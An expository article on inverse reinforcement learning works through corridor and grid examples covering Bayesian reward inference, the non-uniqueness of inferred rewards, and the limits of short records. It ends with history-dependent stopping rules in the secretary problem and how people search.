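# Inferring an agent's reward function from short records of history-dependent decisions

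## Background: how a reward function is inferred from actions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's reward function from a record of its actions. A reward function represents what the agent wants by assigning a number to each thing it might do or bring about. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes the reward function and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives the examples of an economist watching workers choose between job offers, a health researcher who sees which treatments physicians order and wants to know how they trade risk against benefit, and an engineer with recordings of expert pilots. Rawat and Rust (2026) write in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the largest published application they know of used 110 million trips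 from Google Maps to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

In 1964, Kalman asked whether someone watching an optimal controller could recover the cost function it minimizes (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*). Economists took up related questions in the 1970s. Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in 1998, and two years later he and Andrew Ng published algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

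People use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) for two purposes. Some want a machine to imitate an expert, so any reward that produces good imitation will do. Others want to know what the agent actually prefers, so a reward can be wrong even if it reproduces the agent's behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2023) draw this distinction in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and write mainly for the second group.

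### A corridor with two doors

As an example, a walker is in a corridor of three squares, numbered 1 to 3 from left to right, with a door at each end. The walker starts on square 2 and moves one square left or right at every step. Stepping left from square 1 or right from square 3 takes the walker through a door and ends the walk. Leaving by the right-hand door gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0.

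This is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of a decision that unfolds over time. Its states are the three squares and the two doors, and its actions are left and right. Its transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. Here every move succeeds, but in general a move can fail. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the walker got there. The reward function r(s, a) gives the payoff for taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t. Here γ is 0.9. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one walk, for example right from square 2, then right from square 3.

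A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward the walker can expect from there by following it. Square 2 has a value of about 0.38 if the walker tosses a coin at every square. Always walking right raises this to 0.9, the highest value any policy can achieve there, because the reward of 1 is discounted for arriving one step late. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value from every state, and an MDP of this kind always has at least one optimal policy that depends only on the current state.

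The Q-function gives the value of a single action: Q(s, a) is what the walker can expect after taking action a now and behaving optimally from then on. The best value V and the Q-function satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′), with V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over the actions a,

where the sum runs over the possible next states. One can solve it by guessing V, computing the right-hand side, putting the result back in as the new guess, and repeating until the numbers settle. For the corridor they settle as follows; the last column belongs to the Boltzmann rule explained below.

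| Square | Q of left | Q of right | Best value V | Chance of going right, Boltzmann choice with β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1 | 1 | 0.72 |

In an IRL problem, the observer knows the squares, the moves and the discount factor, and has one or more of the walker's trajectories, but does not know the reward. *Recognition of Agents Based on Observation of Their Sequential Behavior* (Qiao and Beling, 2013) describes the problem as three items: the MDP without its reward, any prior beliefs the observer has about the reward, and the observed trajectories.

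### Three assumptions about how reward leads to action

Trajectories contain no rewards, so the observer needs an assumption about how the agent chooses actions based on its reward function. Most IRL algorithms use one of three such assumptions.

Ng and Russell assumed that the agent always takes an action with the highest Q. This assumption is simple but brittle, because a single step left from square 2 rules out the right-hand-door reward even if the walker merely stumbled.

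Boltzmann choice is more forgiving. It makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value:

p(a | s, r) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b)),

where the sum runs over all the actions b available in s. The number β measures how reliably the agent picks the better action. At β = 0 the agent tosses a coin, and as β grows the agent approaches optimality. Mistakes become rarer as they become more expensive, which the table shows well. On squares 2 and 3 a wrong step costs only a short delay, and a walker with β = 5 makes it nearly three times in ten. On square 1 a wrong step takes the walker out of the wrong door for good, and its probability is under 2%.

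The third assumption, maximum causal entropy, comes from Ziebart. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive it from the aim of assuming as little as possible. If the reward is a weighted sum of features of the situation, such as distance or slope, the method selects the most random policy among those that collect the same expected amount of each feature as the demonstrator. The reward weights are the penalties that enforce this match. The resulting agent behaves as if it received its reward plus a bonus for randomising. Its choice probabilities have the same exponential form as before, but Q is computed with a smoothed maximum, (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(s′, b)), in place of the best value of the next state.

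The two exponential rules are easy to confuse, but they can give quite different probabilities. A Boltzmann agent rates each action as if it would act perfectly afterwards, while a maximum-entropy agent accounts for its own later randomness and receives a bonus for it. In the corridor with β = 5, a Boltzmann agent goes right from square 3 with probability 0.72. For a maximum-entropy agent whose bonus stops when the walk ends, the probability is 0.50, because leaving by the door earns the reward but forfeits the bonus, and the two nearly cancel.

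Economists arrived at the maximum-entropy formula from different assumptions. In their dynamic discrete choice models, the agent makes no mistakes. It adds a private random shock to the value of each option, then chooses the option with the highest total. Kang proves that if the shocks follow a suitably scaled Gumbel distribution, this agent and the maximum-entropy agent produce exactly the same distribution of trajectories. An observer therefore cannot tell from the data whether an odd step was a mistake or had a reason the observer missed.

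None of the three is a serious theory of human psychology. Skalse and Abate note that human data differ observably from data generated under these assumptions. Statisticians call this mismatch misspecification.

### The Bayesian formula

In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recast the problem as one of updating beliefs. The observer starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate reward function, and treats every observed action as evidence. After seeing actions a₁ to a_k in states s₁ to s_k,

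p(r | observations) ∝ p(r) × p(a₁ | s₁, r) × … × p(a_k | s_k, r).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by its total over all candidate rewards turns it into probabilities. Ramachandran and Amir used Boltzmann choice for the factors. The transition probabilities cancel because they don't depend on the agent's reward function.

Suppose the observer of the corridor considers two rewards, 1 for leaving by the right-hand door or 1 for leaving by the left-hand door, and gives each a prior of one half. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing*, set up the same kind of problem on a grid with three possible goals and an equal prior on each. The walker steps right from square 2. With β = 5, this step has probability 0.70 under the first reward and, by symmetry, 0.30 under the second, so the posterior for the right-hand door is 0.70. The walker then steps right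 again, through the door. This step has probability 0.72 under the first reward but only 0.017 under the second, because a walker who wanted the left-hand door would be giving up the whole reward. Multiplying these probabilities by the previous posteriors and normalising gives 0.99 for the right-hand door.

Multiplying one factor per step is valid only if the agent follows a stationary policy, which Ramachandran and Amir explicitly assume. Such a policy does not change with time or with what the agent did and saw earlier, so, given the reward, each action depends only on the current state. Otherwise, the factor for the second step would have to account for the first step.

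The prior can encode what the observer already knows about the rewards. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer who knows nothing about them, a Gaussian or Laplace prior when most states probably matter little, and a Beta prior, with its mass at the two extremes, for tasks in which a few goal states have high rewards and the rest do not. With more than a handful of states, nobody can list every possible reward function, so they sample from the posterior by a random walk through the space of reward functions. Each new reward function requires solving the MDP again for new Q-values. This is the main computational burden, and they reduce it by starting each solution from the previous optimal policy, which usually needs little or no change. They also prove that if the observer needs a policy rather than a reward function, the best choice is the optimal policy for the average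 reward under the posterior.

### Why the reward is not unique

More data sharpen the posterior only up to a point. Even if the observer watched the walker forever and learned its policy exactly, many reward functions would still fit that policy.

The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy is then optimal, including the agent's, so the hypothesis that the agent wants nothing always fits the data if we assume it acts optimally. Ng and Russell called this kind of problem degeneracy. They proposed choosing, among the rewards that fit, the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin, which a linear program can find. This is a sensible convention, but the data don't favour a wide margin over a narrow one. Ramachandran and Amir later showed that, for a fully known optimal policy, this choice amounts to taking the most probable reward under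 a Laplace prior.

The scale of the reward is also arbitrary. Multiplying the reward for the right-hand door by ten does not change the optimal policy. Under Boltzmann choice, it makes the walker more consistent, but so does multiplying β by ten, and only the product of the reward and β enters the formula. An observer who does not know β therefore cannot learn the size of the reward. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of IRL in transport research, describes this as a trade-off between reward and noise scale.

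A subtler change has the name potential-based shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, with zero for states where the episode ends, and replace the reward for a step from s to s′ by

r(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along any trajectory, the added shaping terms cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. The returns of all trajectories from that state therefore change by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping and positive rescaling preserve optimal policies, and that any other change can fail to do so unless one assumes more about the environment.

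The corridor shows how different two such rewards can look. Let Φ be the best value V from the table. The shaped reward is then 0 for every step right, including the step through the door, and negative for every step left (−0.81 on square 1, about −0.17 on square 2 and −0.19 on square 3). The original reward describes a walker who wants to get out by the right-hand door, while the shaped reward describes one who dislikes going left. Both give the same optimal policy and the same Boltzmann probabilities, because shaping shifts the Q-values of both actions on a square by the same amount. Observing more walks therefore can't distinguish the two rewards, and the posterior odds between them always equal the prior odds.

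Both explanations predict the same behavior in this corridor, but their predictions differ if the right-hand door is blocked, so that a step right from square 3 leads nowhere. A walker who wanted only to leave by that door now has nothing to gain and no reason to prefer either direction, while a walker who is penalized for each leftward step still tries to go right.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step is a special case. It leaves the best actions unchanged only when the agent cannot influence how long the episode lasts, as in a process that never ends. In the corridor, the walker can end the episode by stepping out of the door. An extra 0.2 per step makes pacing up and down forever worth 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, while stepping out of the door from square 3 is worth 1.2, so the walker never leaves.

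How much freedom remains depends on the assumption about choice. Cao and colleagues settle the question for maximum-entropy agents. Pick any value v(s) for each state, and exactly one reward produces both those values and the observed policy π:

r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. The corridor has three squares with two actions each, so there are six unknown rewards. The policy has one independent probability per square, which gives three known numbers. This leaves three degrees of freedom, one for each square.

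An optimal agent's policy reveals which action is best but not by how much, so the penalty for stepping left could be a thousandth or a thousand. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly what each assumption about the agent leaves undetermined. By their results, a fully known Boltzmann policy with known β narrows the reward down further than an optimal policy does, because the frequency of an error carries information about how much reward the agent loses by making it. This relies on the errors following the exponential formula exactly.

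Observing the same agent in a second environment helps identify its reward function. Cao and colleagues prove that two policies for the same reward function, under different discount factors or sufficiently different transition probabilities, determine that function up to an added constant. In the corridor, watching the walker with the door open and again with it blocked would distinguish a wish to leave from a dislike of going left.

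All of this assumes unlimited data and an agent that chooses according to the model. In practice, the observer may see only a few steps of a trajectory that stops well before the agent reaches its goal. The agent may choose suboptimally, and its errors need not follow the exponential formula. Its action may also depend on earlier events as well as the current state. In the secretary problem, for example, an employer interviews applicants one at a time and may decide when to stop based on how long it has been since the last good one.

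## What a few observed steps can reveal about a reward

A walker stands in a long corridor with one possible goal far to the left and another far to the right. An observer gives 1 to 1 odds on which goal the walker is pursuing. At each step, the walker moves toward its goal with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2.

The walker steps right. This step has probability 0.8 if the walker wants the right-hand goal and 0.2 if it wants the left-hand one, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favor of the right-hand goal by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Two more steps to the right each multiply the odds by 4 again. If the odds started at 1 to 1, they are now 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%, even though the walker may still be far from either goal.

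Now suppose both goals lie to the right, one beyond the other. A step to the right has probability 0.8 under either goal, so after three steps the odds are still 1 to 1. They stay there until the walker reaches the nearer goal and either stops or walks on. A step is informative only if its probability differs between the candidate rewards, so a single step at a fork can reveal more than thirty steps along a path that leads to both goals.

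Three steps can also mislead. With the goals in opposite directions, the possible records are as follows.

| Steps toward the true goal | How often this happens | Resulting odds for the true goal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.2% | 64 to 1 |
| 2 | 38.4% | 4 to 1 |
| 1 | 9.6% | 1 to 4 |
| 0 | 0.8% | 1 to 64 |

About one record in ten points to the wrong goal.

The fixed probability of 0.8 makes inference easier for the observer. Under Boltzmann choice, the first steps of a long walk are the least informative, because discounting brings the Q-values close together when the reward is far away. Take β = 5 and a discount factor of 0.9, as in the three-square corridor, but start the walker ten steps from each door. The probability that its first step is toward the door it wants is now only 0.59, and three steps at that probability raise the odds in favor of that door to about 3 to 1 instead of 64 to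 1.

An observer who can choose where the agent starts can look for places where the candidate rewards predict different actions. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an earlier rule for this, under which the observer requests the demonstration where it is least sure of the expert's next actions. But on a square where every candidate reward makes all actions equally likely, the observer is as unsure as possible and still learns nothing from the step. The useful part of the uncertainty is the part that knowing the reward would remove.

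### Why averages over a trajectory fail on short records

Many IRL methods compare whole trajectories instead of single steps. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, r(s) = w·φ(s). The feature expectation of a policy π is the discounted amount of each feature that it collects on average,

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …],

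and the value of the policy is w·μ(π). Two policies with the same feature expectation therefore have the same value, whatever the weights are. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give the approximate version: if the two feature expectations differ by at most ε in total and no weight is larger than 1 in size, the values differ by at most ε.

The algorithm chooses reward weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by as much as possible. It solves the MDP for those weights, adds the resulting policy to its collection, and repeats until the learner's feature expectations are close to the expert's. Abbeel and Ng point out that the learner then performs almost as well as the expert under the expert's own reward, although it may never recover that reward.

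Even the imitation guarantee fails for a short record, because the feature expectation covers the agent's entire future and the first n steps hold only 1 − γⁿ of the discounted weight. With γ = 0.95, six steps hold about 26% of the weight, and it takes 14 steps to reach half and 45 to reach 90%. With γ = 0.99, six steps hold under 6%. *Behavior Pattern Recognition using A New Representation Model* (Qiao and Beling, 2013) used a 0.95 discount and six-step records to see what an observer can learn before the agent arrives.

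The missing 74% also includes the goal. If every square has its own feature and the walker is heading for a square ten steps away, then after six steps the estimated feature expectation is zero at the goal, just as it is at squares the walker never meant to visit. Collecting a thousand six-step records removes the random variation, but the estimate at the goal is still zero.

With a discount factor of 0.95, the discounted visits of an endless walk add up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. The first six steps account for 5.3 of these, so the estimate misses the true feature expectation by 14.7. Even if a learner matched the estimate perfectly, the bound would guarantee only that its reward is within 14.7 of the expert's, and no policy can earn more than 20.

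One partial remedy is to compare shortened trajectories with alternatives shortened in the same way. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) does this by adding shortened copies of each trajectory to the data. Copies two-thirds and one-third as long as the original count roughly in proportion to their length, partly because the cost of a short trajectory can respond less to a change in the cost function's weights. However, every copy drops the beginning of the demonstration and keeps the end, including the goal. For a record that lacks its ending, the fair comparison would be with policies that plan over the full horizon but are observed for only six steps.

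Methods that score each action separately already account for what happens after the record ends. The factor for a step right compares Q(s, right) with Q(s, left), and a Q-value includes everything the agent can expect afterwards. The observer calculates this future from the model of the environment, so a step toward a goal ten squares away counts as evidence for that goal even if the record stops long before the agent reaches it. However, an error in the model then directly affects the result. On Qiao and Beling's six-step records, per-action scoring told two kinds of agent apart far better than feature expectations did.

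Scoring actions separately also makes their order irrelevant. In an earlier paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process*, Qiao and Beling compare watching an expert move through a series of states with asking the expert what they would do in each one. The two likelihoods differ only by a constant, so both kinds of data support the same conclusions about the reward. This again assumes a stationary policy.

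### Gaussian process IRL, step by step

In a paper presented at the American Control Conference in 2011, Qiao and Beling address how to infer a reward from records that cover only part of the state space.

The method first turns actions into comparisons. Suppose the walker can step left, step right or stay put, and it steps right. The observer records two preferences for this square, Q(right) > Q(left) and Q(right) > Q(stay). If the walker steps right on one visit and left on another, the observer treats both actions as optimal and records a tie. If the walker changed its action because of something that happened between the two visits, the observer would wrongly conclude that it was indifferent.

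Each comparison then gets a probability. The method adds normally distributed noise of size σ to each of the two actions, so that the probability of observing a preference for action a over action b is

Φ( (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)) / (√2 σ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the Q-values are equal, this is 0.5. If a leads by σ, it is 0.76, and if a leads by 2σ, it is 0.92. A tie contributes the factor exp(−½(Q(s, a) − Q(s, b))²), which is largest when the two values coincide.

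The prior comes from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. Qiao and Beling describe each state by a list of features and give the reward for each action its own Gaussian process with mean zero. The covariance between the rewards at two states is

k(s, s′) = exp(−½ κ |s − s′|²),

plus a noise term when the two states are the same. States with nearly identical features therefore have nearly identical rewards. At a distance of 1/√κ the correlation is 0.61, and at three times that distance it is 0.01.

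The most probable reward minimises

U(r) = ½ Σ rₐᵀ Kₐ⁻¹ rₐ + ½ Σ (Q-gap)² − Σ ln Φ(Q-gap / (√2 σ)).

The first sum, over the actions, uses the covariance table Kₐ to penalise rewards that jump between similar states. The second, over the ties, and the third, over the preferences, penalise a poor fit to the observed actions. The method assumes that after any first step the agent continues to act as observed. This fixes the future policy, so every Q-value is a linear function of the rewards and every term of U is convex. The problem therefore has no false minima, and Newton's method can solve it. Qiao proves in the 2012 doctoral dissertation *Machine Approaches to Epistemic Learning with Application to Decision Strategy Recognition* that the main computations are all convex problems.

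The method chooses the values of κ and the noise levels that make the observed preferences most probable after averaging over all rewards. It approximates this average near the current best reward. Averaging penalizes a prior flexible enough to fit anything. The method alternates between fitting the reward and adjusting these values.

Finally, the Gaussian process predicts the reward at states the observer never saw. The prediction is a weighted combination of the fitted rewards at observed states, with the most weight on similar states. Its variance grows with distance from the observed states, and far from all of them the prediction approaches zero.

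In a grid world where moves often failed, Qiao and Beling inferred rewards from between 5 and 100 trajectories and tested the resulting policies on 1,000 new grids. Their apprentices reached the teacher's goal more often than apprentices trained with Ng and Russell's linear program, especially when there were few trajectories. They also tested the method on an underpowered car that had to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The method was given the right action in only half of the states, for example 60 out of 120, and predicted the reward for the rest. The resulting policy escaped about as quickly as one trained on the true reward.

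These tests measure imitation, and one result suggests that the inferred reward may not match the agent's actual goal. On a 30-by-30 grid, computing a good policy took 35 seconds with the Gaussian process reward and 75 seconds with the linear one. Qiao and Beling suspect that their method tends to produce shaped rewards, which guide a learner at every step but, as in the three-square corridor, can look very different from a single reward at the destination.

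The observed preferences constrain only the differences between Q-values on the same square. The prior determines the overall size of the reward, the choice among shaped rewards that predict the same actions, and every value at a state missing from the record. This works well for a reward that varies smoothly, such as a dislike of steep ground, but badly for a goal that occupies one square, because the kernel spreads the reward over the neighbouring squares. Short records are a further problem for the 2011 version because its transition matrices cover only the observed states, so a goal outside them cannot affect the Q-values. Six steps toward a distant goal would look like a preference for walking in that direction.

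### Planning less far ahead

An observer with little data can also restrict how far ahead the method plans. The discount factor controls this, since an agent with a discount of 0.99 still gives a reward 100 steps away more than a third of its full weight, while one with 0.9 practically ignores it. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether IRL should use the agent's true discount factor γ₀ or a smaller one, γ̂. They bound the value that the learned policy loses, compared with the expert's, by

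(2R/(1 − γ̂)²) √( log(|S| M / 2δ) / 2N ) + R (γ₀ − γ̂) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂)).

Here R is the largest possible reward, |S| the number of states, N the number of observed state-action pairs, and δ the probability that the bound fails. M is the number of policies that are optimal for at least one allowed reward. It grows with γ̂ if all allowed rewards agree on which action gives the highest immediate reward in each state. The first term is the risk of overfitting a small sample, which rises with γ̂ because longer planning gives the method more policies to choose from. The second term is the error from short-sighted planning, which falls to zero as γ̂ approaches γ₀. The sum should be smallest at an intermediate value of γ̂.

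The theorem gives only a rough idea of how large the effect is. With γ₀ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, and the second term alone is 90 at γ̂ = 0.9. The derivation in the paper's appendix also has N in the numerator under the square root, while the theorem has it in the denominator.

The experiments are better evidence. Xu and colleagues ran two IRL algorithms on four kinds of grid world with 100 or 225 squares and a true discount factor of 0.99. They measured error by counting the squares where the learned policy and the expert chose different actions. The discount factor γ̂ that gave the fewest errors was below 0.99 in all four, whatever the amount of data. With limited data, errors fell as γ̂ rose to that value, then increased sharply as it rose further.

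With the very smallest samples, the best discount factor was relatively high, because long-range planning lets a handful of observed actions provide information about the squares around them. It dropped steeply with a moderate amount of data and then rose again. A shorter horizon therefore helps mainly when data are moderately scarce. The observer also has to find the right discount factor. Xu and colleagues did this by fitting 20 different values to four-fifths of the data and testing them on the remaining fifth, which would be about one step in a record of six.

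Counting correctly predicted actions also doesn't show whether the inferred reward is right. A method that plans only a few steps ahead cannot explain a long walk by a reward at the end. It has to place some reward along the way, which misrepresents what the walker wants.

### Borrowing from other tasks

Research on learning from few demonstrations usually counts whole demonstrations, which can be long. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains simulated robots to run or hop from 10, 5, 3 or 1 expert trajectories. With a single trajectory, the three robots still earned 91%, 84% and 75% of the reward they earned with ten. But an episode in these simulators typically lasts up to a thousand steps, and a running robot's goal is evident in every step, so we can conclude little from this result about inferring a reward from six steps toward an unseen goal.

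If the record itself is uninformative, the information has to come from elsewhere, and the obvious place is other agents doing similar things. Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learn a prior from such data. Their reward function is a neural network that takes images as input. For each training task, they split the demonstrations into two sets. Starting from common network weights θ, they make a small correction that improves the fit to the first set,

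θ′ = θ − α ∇L₁(θ),

where L₁ measures the misfit and α the size of the correction. They then adjust θ so that the corrected weights θ′ fit the second set well, across all tasks. The result is a starting point from which a few corrections lead to a sensible reward for a new task. Keeping the reward close to θ acts roughly like a Gaussian prior centred there.

The experiments took place in simulated houses, where an agent had to walk to an object or place, or pick something up and carry it elsewhere. Each method received five demonstrations per new task.

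| Task | Success with learned prior | Success from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying, familiar houses | 52.3% | 42.4% |
| Walking, familiar houses | 90.7% | 87.9% |
| Carrying, new houses | 56.3% | 48.1% |
| Walking, new houses | 91.0% | 89.9% |

The prior helped most on the harder carrying tasks. The paper also gives an overall success rate for familiar houses of 77.3% against 65.4%, but this 11.9-point difference is larger than the gain on either type of task, so the separate figures are safer to use. Ordinary pre-training, which fits one reward network to all earlier tasks and then adapts it, did worse than starting from scratch. In a second test, on maps from a simple two-dimensional game, the learned prior lost its advantage once the new task had about 20 demonstrations.

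*Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019) presents PEMIRL, a method that can infer a reward from a single demonstration. It infers a hidden variable that represents the task, and the reward depends on that variable. However, when Liu and Zhang (2026) tested PEMIRL in *Generalize and Guide*, its average success rate was only 11.0% across nine simulated navigation and robot-arm tasks. They attribute this to the amount of training PEMIRL needs, because that training has to improve results on one target task within a fixed budget. PEMIRL is meant to adapt quickly to many tasks, so the comparison does not suit it.

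Liu and Zhang's method needs demonstrations of related tasks, a few demonstrations of the target task, and practice in the target environment. One network learns to predict whether an action belongs to the same task as a given demonstration. A second estimates how many steps separate a state from those the expert visited, and the agent earns extra reward for reducing this distance. The method succeeded 81.2% of the time, on average 24.7 points better than the best competitor on each task. On one button-pressing task, five demonstrations were enough for an 80% success rate.

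The best competitor on average, at 40.7%, trained on the related tasks and then copied the demonstrated actions directly instead of inferring a reward. Liu and Zhang conclude that a reliable reward is harder to infer from so little data than a policy. Their own reward also poorly describes what the demonstrator wanted, since the bonus for returning to the expert's states is close to a shaping term and serves to speed up practice.

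A prior learned from other tasks has the same weakness as the Gaussian process's smooth prior. It fills gaps in the record with what is usual, so an agent with an unusual aim will look ordinary until the data are strong enough to show otherwise.

### Demonstrators who want to be understood

So far the agent has been indifferent to the observer. A teacher isn't, and can make a short record far more informative. Ho and colleagues presented *Showing versus Doing* at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2016. In their model, a teacher anticipates what an observer will conclude from the Bayesian formula with Boltzmann choice, and takes path j with probability

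P(j | r) ∝ P(r | j)^α,

where P(r | j) is the observer's posterior for the true reward after seeing the path, and α sets how strongly the teacher favours the clearest paths.

For example, take a grid three squares wide and two high, with goals in the two upper corners and the walker in the middle of the lower row. To reach the upper-left goal in two steps, it can go up and then left, or left and then up. A first step up is equally likely under either goal, while a first step left favours the upper-left goal. Ho and colleagues prove for a two-goal grid of this size that the route less compatible with the other goal is stronger evidence. The difference is greater if the record ends after one step, because only a step left gives any evidence about which goal the walker has.

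People choose clearer routes when they are showing someone else the goal. Ho and colleagues recruited 60 participants online and told them where the reward was on a grid with three possible goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching it, others for how well a partner did after watching them. On the trials where the route could make a difference, participants who were showing a partner took the clearer route 1.82 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 for those who were only doing the task.

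In a second experiment, another 60 participants crossed a grid on which some tile colours were safe and others lost them points. Participants who were showing took detours to step on safe colours and sometimes walked back and forth between them. On average, they returned to previously visited tiles 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the others. A standard IRL algorithm that treats every path as ordinary doing came closer to the true reward when it learned from the people who were showing. The algorithm therefore benefited from teaching without a model of it, although this may not hold for every kind of detour.

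The detours also cast doubt on the per-step formula's assumption that each action depends only on the current tile. A participant who goes back and forth between two safe tiles and then heads for the exit takes different actions on the same tile, and the choice depends on what the observer has already seen. A rule based on the current tile alone could produce this path only by chance. Records of a few steps rarely include many return visits, so they make it hard to detect that an agent is using its memory.

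## Stopping rules that depend on history, and why a Markov policy cannot express them

In the secretary problem, an employer interviews N applicants for a single job, one at a time and in random order. After each interview, the employer knows how the applicant ranks against the earlier ones but nothing about those still to come. The employer must hire or reject each applicant immediately, cannot return to a rejected applicant, and must hire the last one if the search gets that far. The employer succeeds only by hiring the best of all N applicants.

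A candidate is an applicant who is the best so far. The employer has no reason to hire anyone else before the end, having already met someone better. The i-th applicant is a candidate with probability 1/i, because the best of the first i applicants is equally likely to be in any of the i positions.

### The optimal rule

An employer who hires early will probably miss a better applicant later, but after a long wait has probably already rejected the best one. The optimal compromise is a cutoff rule, under which the employer rejects the first h − 1 applicants and then accepts the next one who is better than all the earlier ones.

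To find the best h, suppose the best applicant comes at place i, which has probability 1/N for every i. A cutoff employer hires this person if i is at least h and no earlier applicant from place h onwards was a candidate. That happens when the best of the first i − 1 applicants was among the h − 1 whom the employer rejected automatically, which has probability (h − 1)/(i − 1). Adding up over i gives the chance of success for any h above 1,

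P(h) = ((h − 1)/N) × (1/(h − 1) + 1/h + … + 1/(N − 1)).

*Progressive stopping heuristics that excel in individual and competitive sequential search* (Rapoport, Seale and Spiliopoulos, 2022) lists the best cutoff as 38 for 100 applicants, which succeeds 37.1% of the time, and 369 for 1,000 applicants, which succeeds 36.8% of the time. As the number of applicants N grows, the best cutoff approaches N/e, about 37% of the applicants, and the chance of success approaches 1/e, also about 37%.

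With 100 applicants, every cutoff from 26 to 51 succeeds about 35% of the time or more, so an employer can use a cutoff far from the optimal one and do nearly as well.

### Two rules that use the past

The cutoff rule needs only the position of the current candidate. Two other rules of thumb also need a record of earlier candidates.

The successive non-candidate rule accepts the first candidate who comes after at least k non-candidates in a row. An employer with k = 2 who meets candidates at places 1, 3 and 6 rejects the one at 3, because only one non-candidate came between places 1 and 3, and hires the one at 6. The candidate count rule rejects the first l candidates and accepts the next. With l = 2, the employer hires the third candidate, wherever that person appears in the search.

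The successive rule works surprisingly well. Candidates become rarer as the search goes on, so a long gap is a sign that the search is well advanced. In a large pool, the best version waits for a gap of about a fifth of the pool and succeeds about 35% of the time, compared with 37% for the best cutoff. The count rule is much worse. Except when it is forced to hire the last applicant and that applicant happens to be the best, it succeeds only if the search contains exactly l + 1 candidates, and the number of candidates varies a lot. With 100 applicants, the average is 5.2, and the best choice, l = 4, succeeds about 21% of the time.

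This ordering fits Rapoport and colleagues' finding that two of the three rules do extremely well when the optimal rule has a single threshold. They recommend the cutoff and successive non-candidate rules for such problems. An earlier paper, *Analysis of heuristic solutions to the best choice problem* (2003), compared three classes of heuristic with the optimal policy.

### How people search

Seale and Rapoport (1997), in *Sequential Decision Making with Relative Ranks*, proposed these rules as descriptions of how people search. They showed participants only ranks, as the standard problem requires, and found no evidence that they improved with practice. Summarizing this line of research, Qiao and Beling say that people's choices tend to look like mixtures of the three rules, with the cutoff in the wrong place.

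People usually stop too early, for reasons that are still in dispute. Bearden, Rapoport and Murphy found that participants also stopped too early in the two experiments of *Sequential Observation and Selection with Rank-Dependent Payoffs* (2006), which paid them more for choosing better applicants instead of paying only for the best one.

*Consumer Search* (Zwick, Rapoport and colleagues, 2001) gives more direct evidence that people use the past. In the experiment, 97 business students in Hong Kong each searched 100 times for the best flat on a list of 20 or 60. Unlike in the standard problem, students could try to go back to an earlier flat, which was still available with probability 0.9^r after r further visits, and half of the groups paid for every visit. The optimal policy still depended only on how many flats the student had seen and whether the current one was the best so far.

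Without a charge for visits, students acted too early. On the list of 20, they first tried to rent a flat after about 11 or 12 visits, when the optimal policy was to wait until 15. With a charge, they searched too long, making about 9 or 10 visits when 6 was optimal.

Zwick and colleagues then asked what made students accept a flat that was the best so far. At a given point in the search, students in all four groups were more likely to accept after a longer gap since the previous candidate. On the short lists, they were also less likely to accept if candidates had been frequent up to then. Zwick and colleagues think that students expected candidates to keep arriving at the same rate. On the long lists, only the gap mattered, perhaps because the screen highlighted the best flat so far, which made the gap easy to see.

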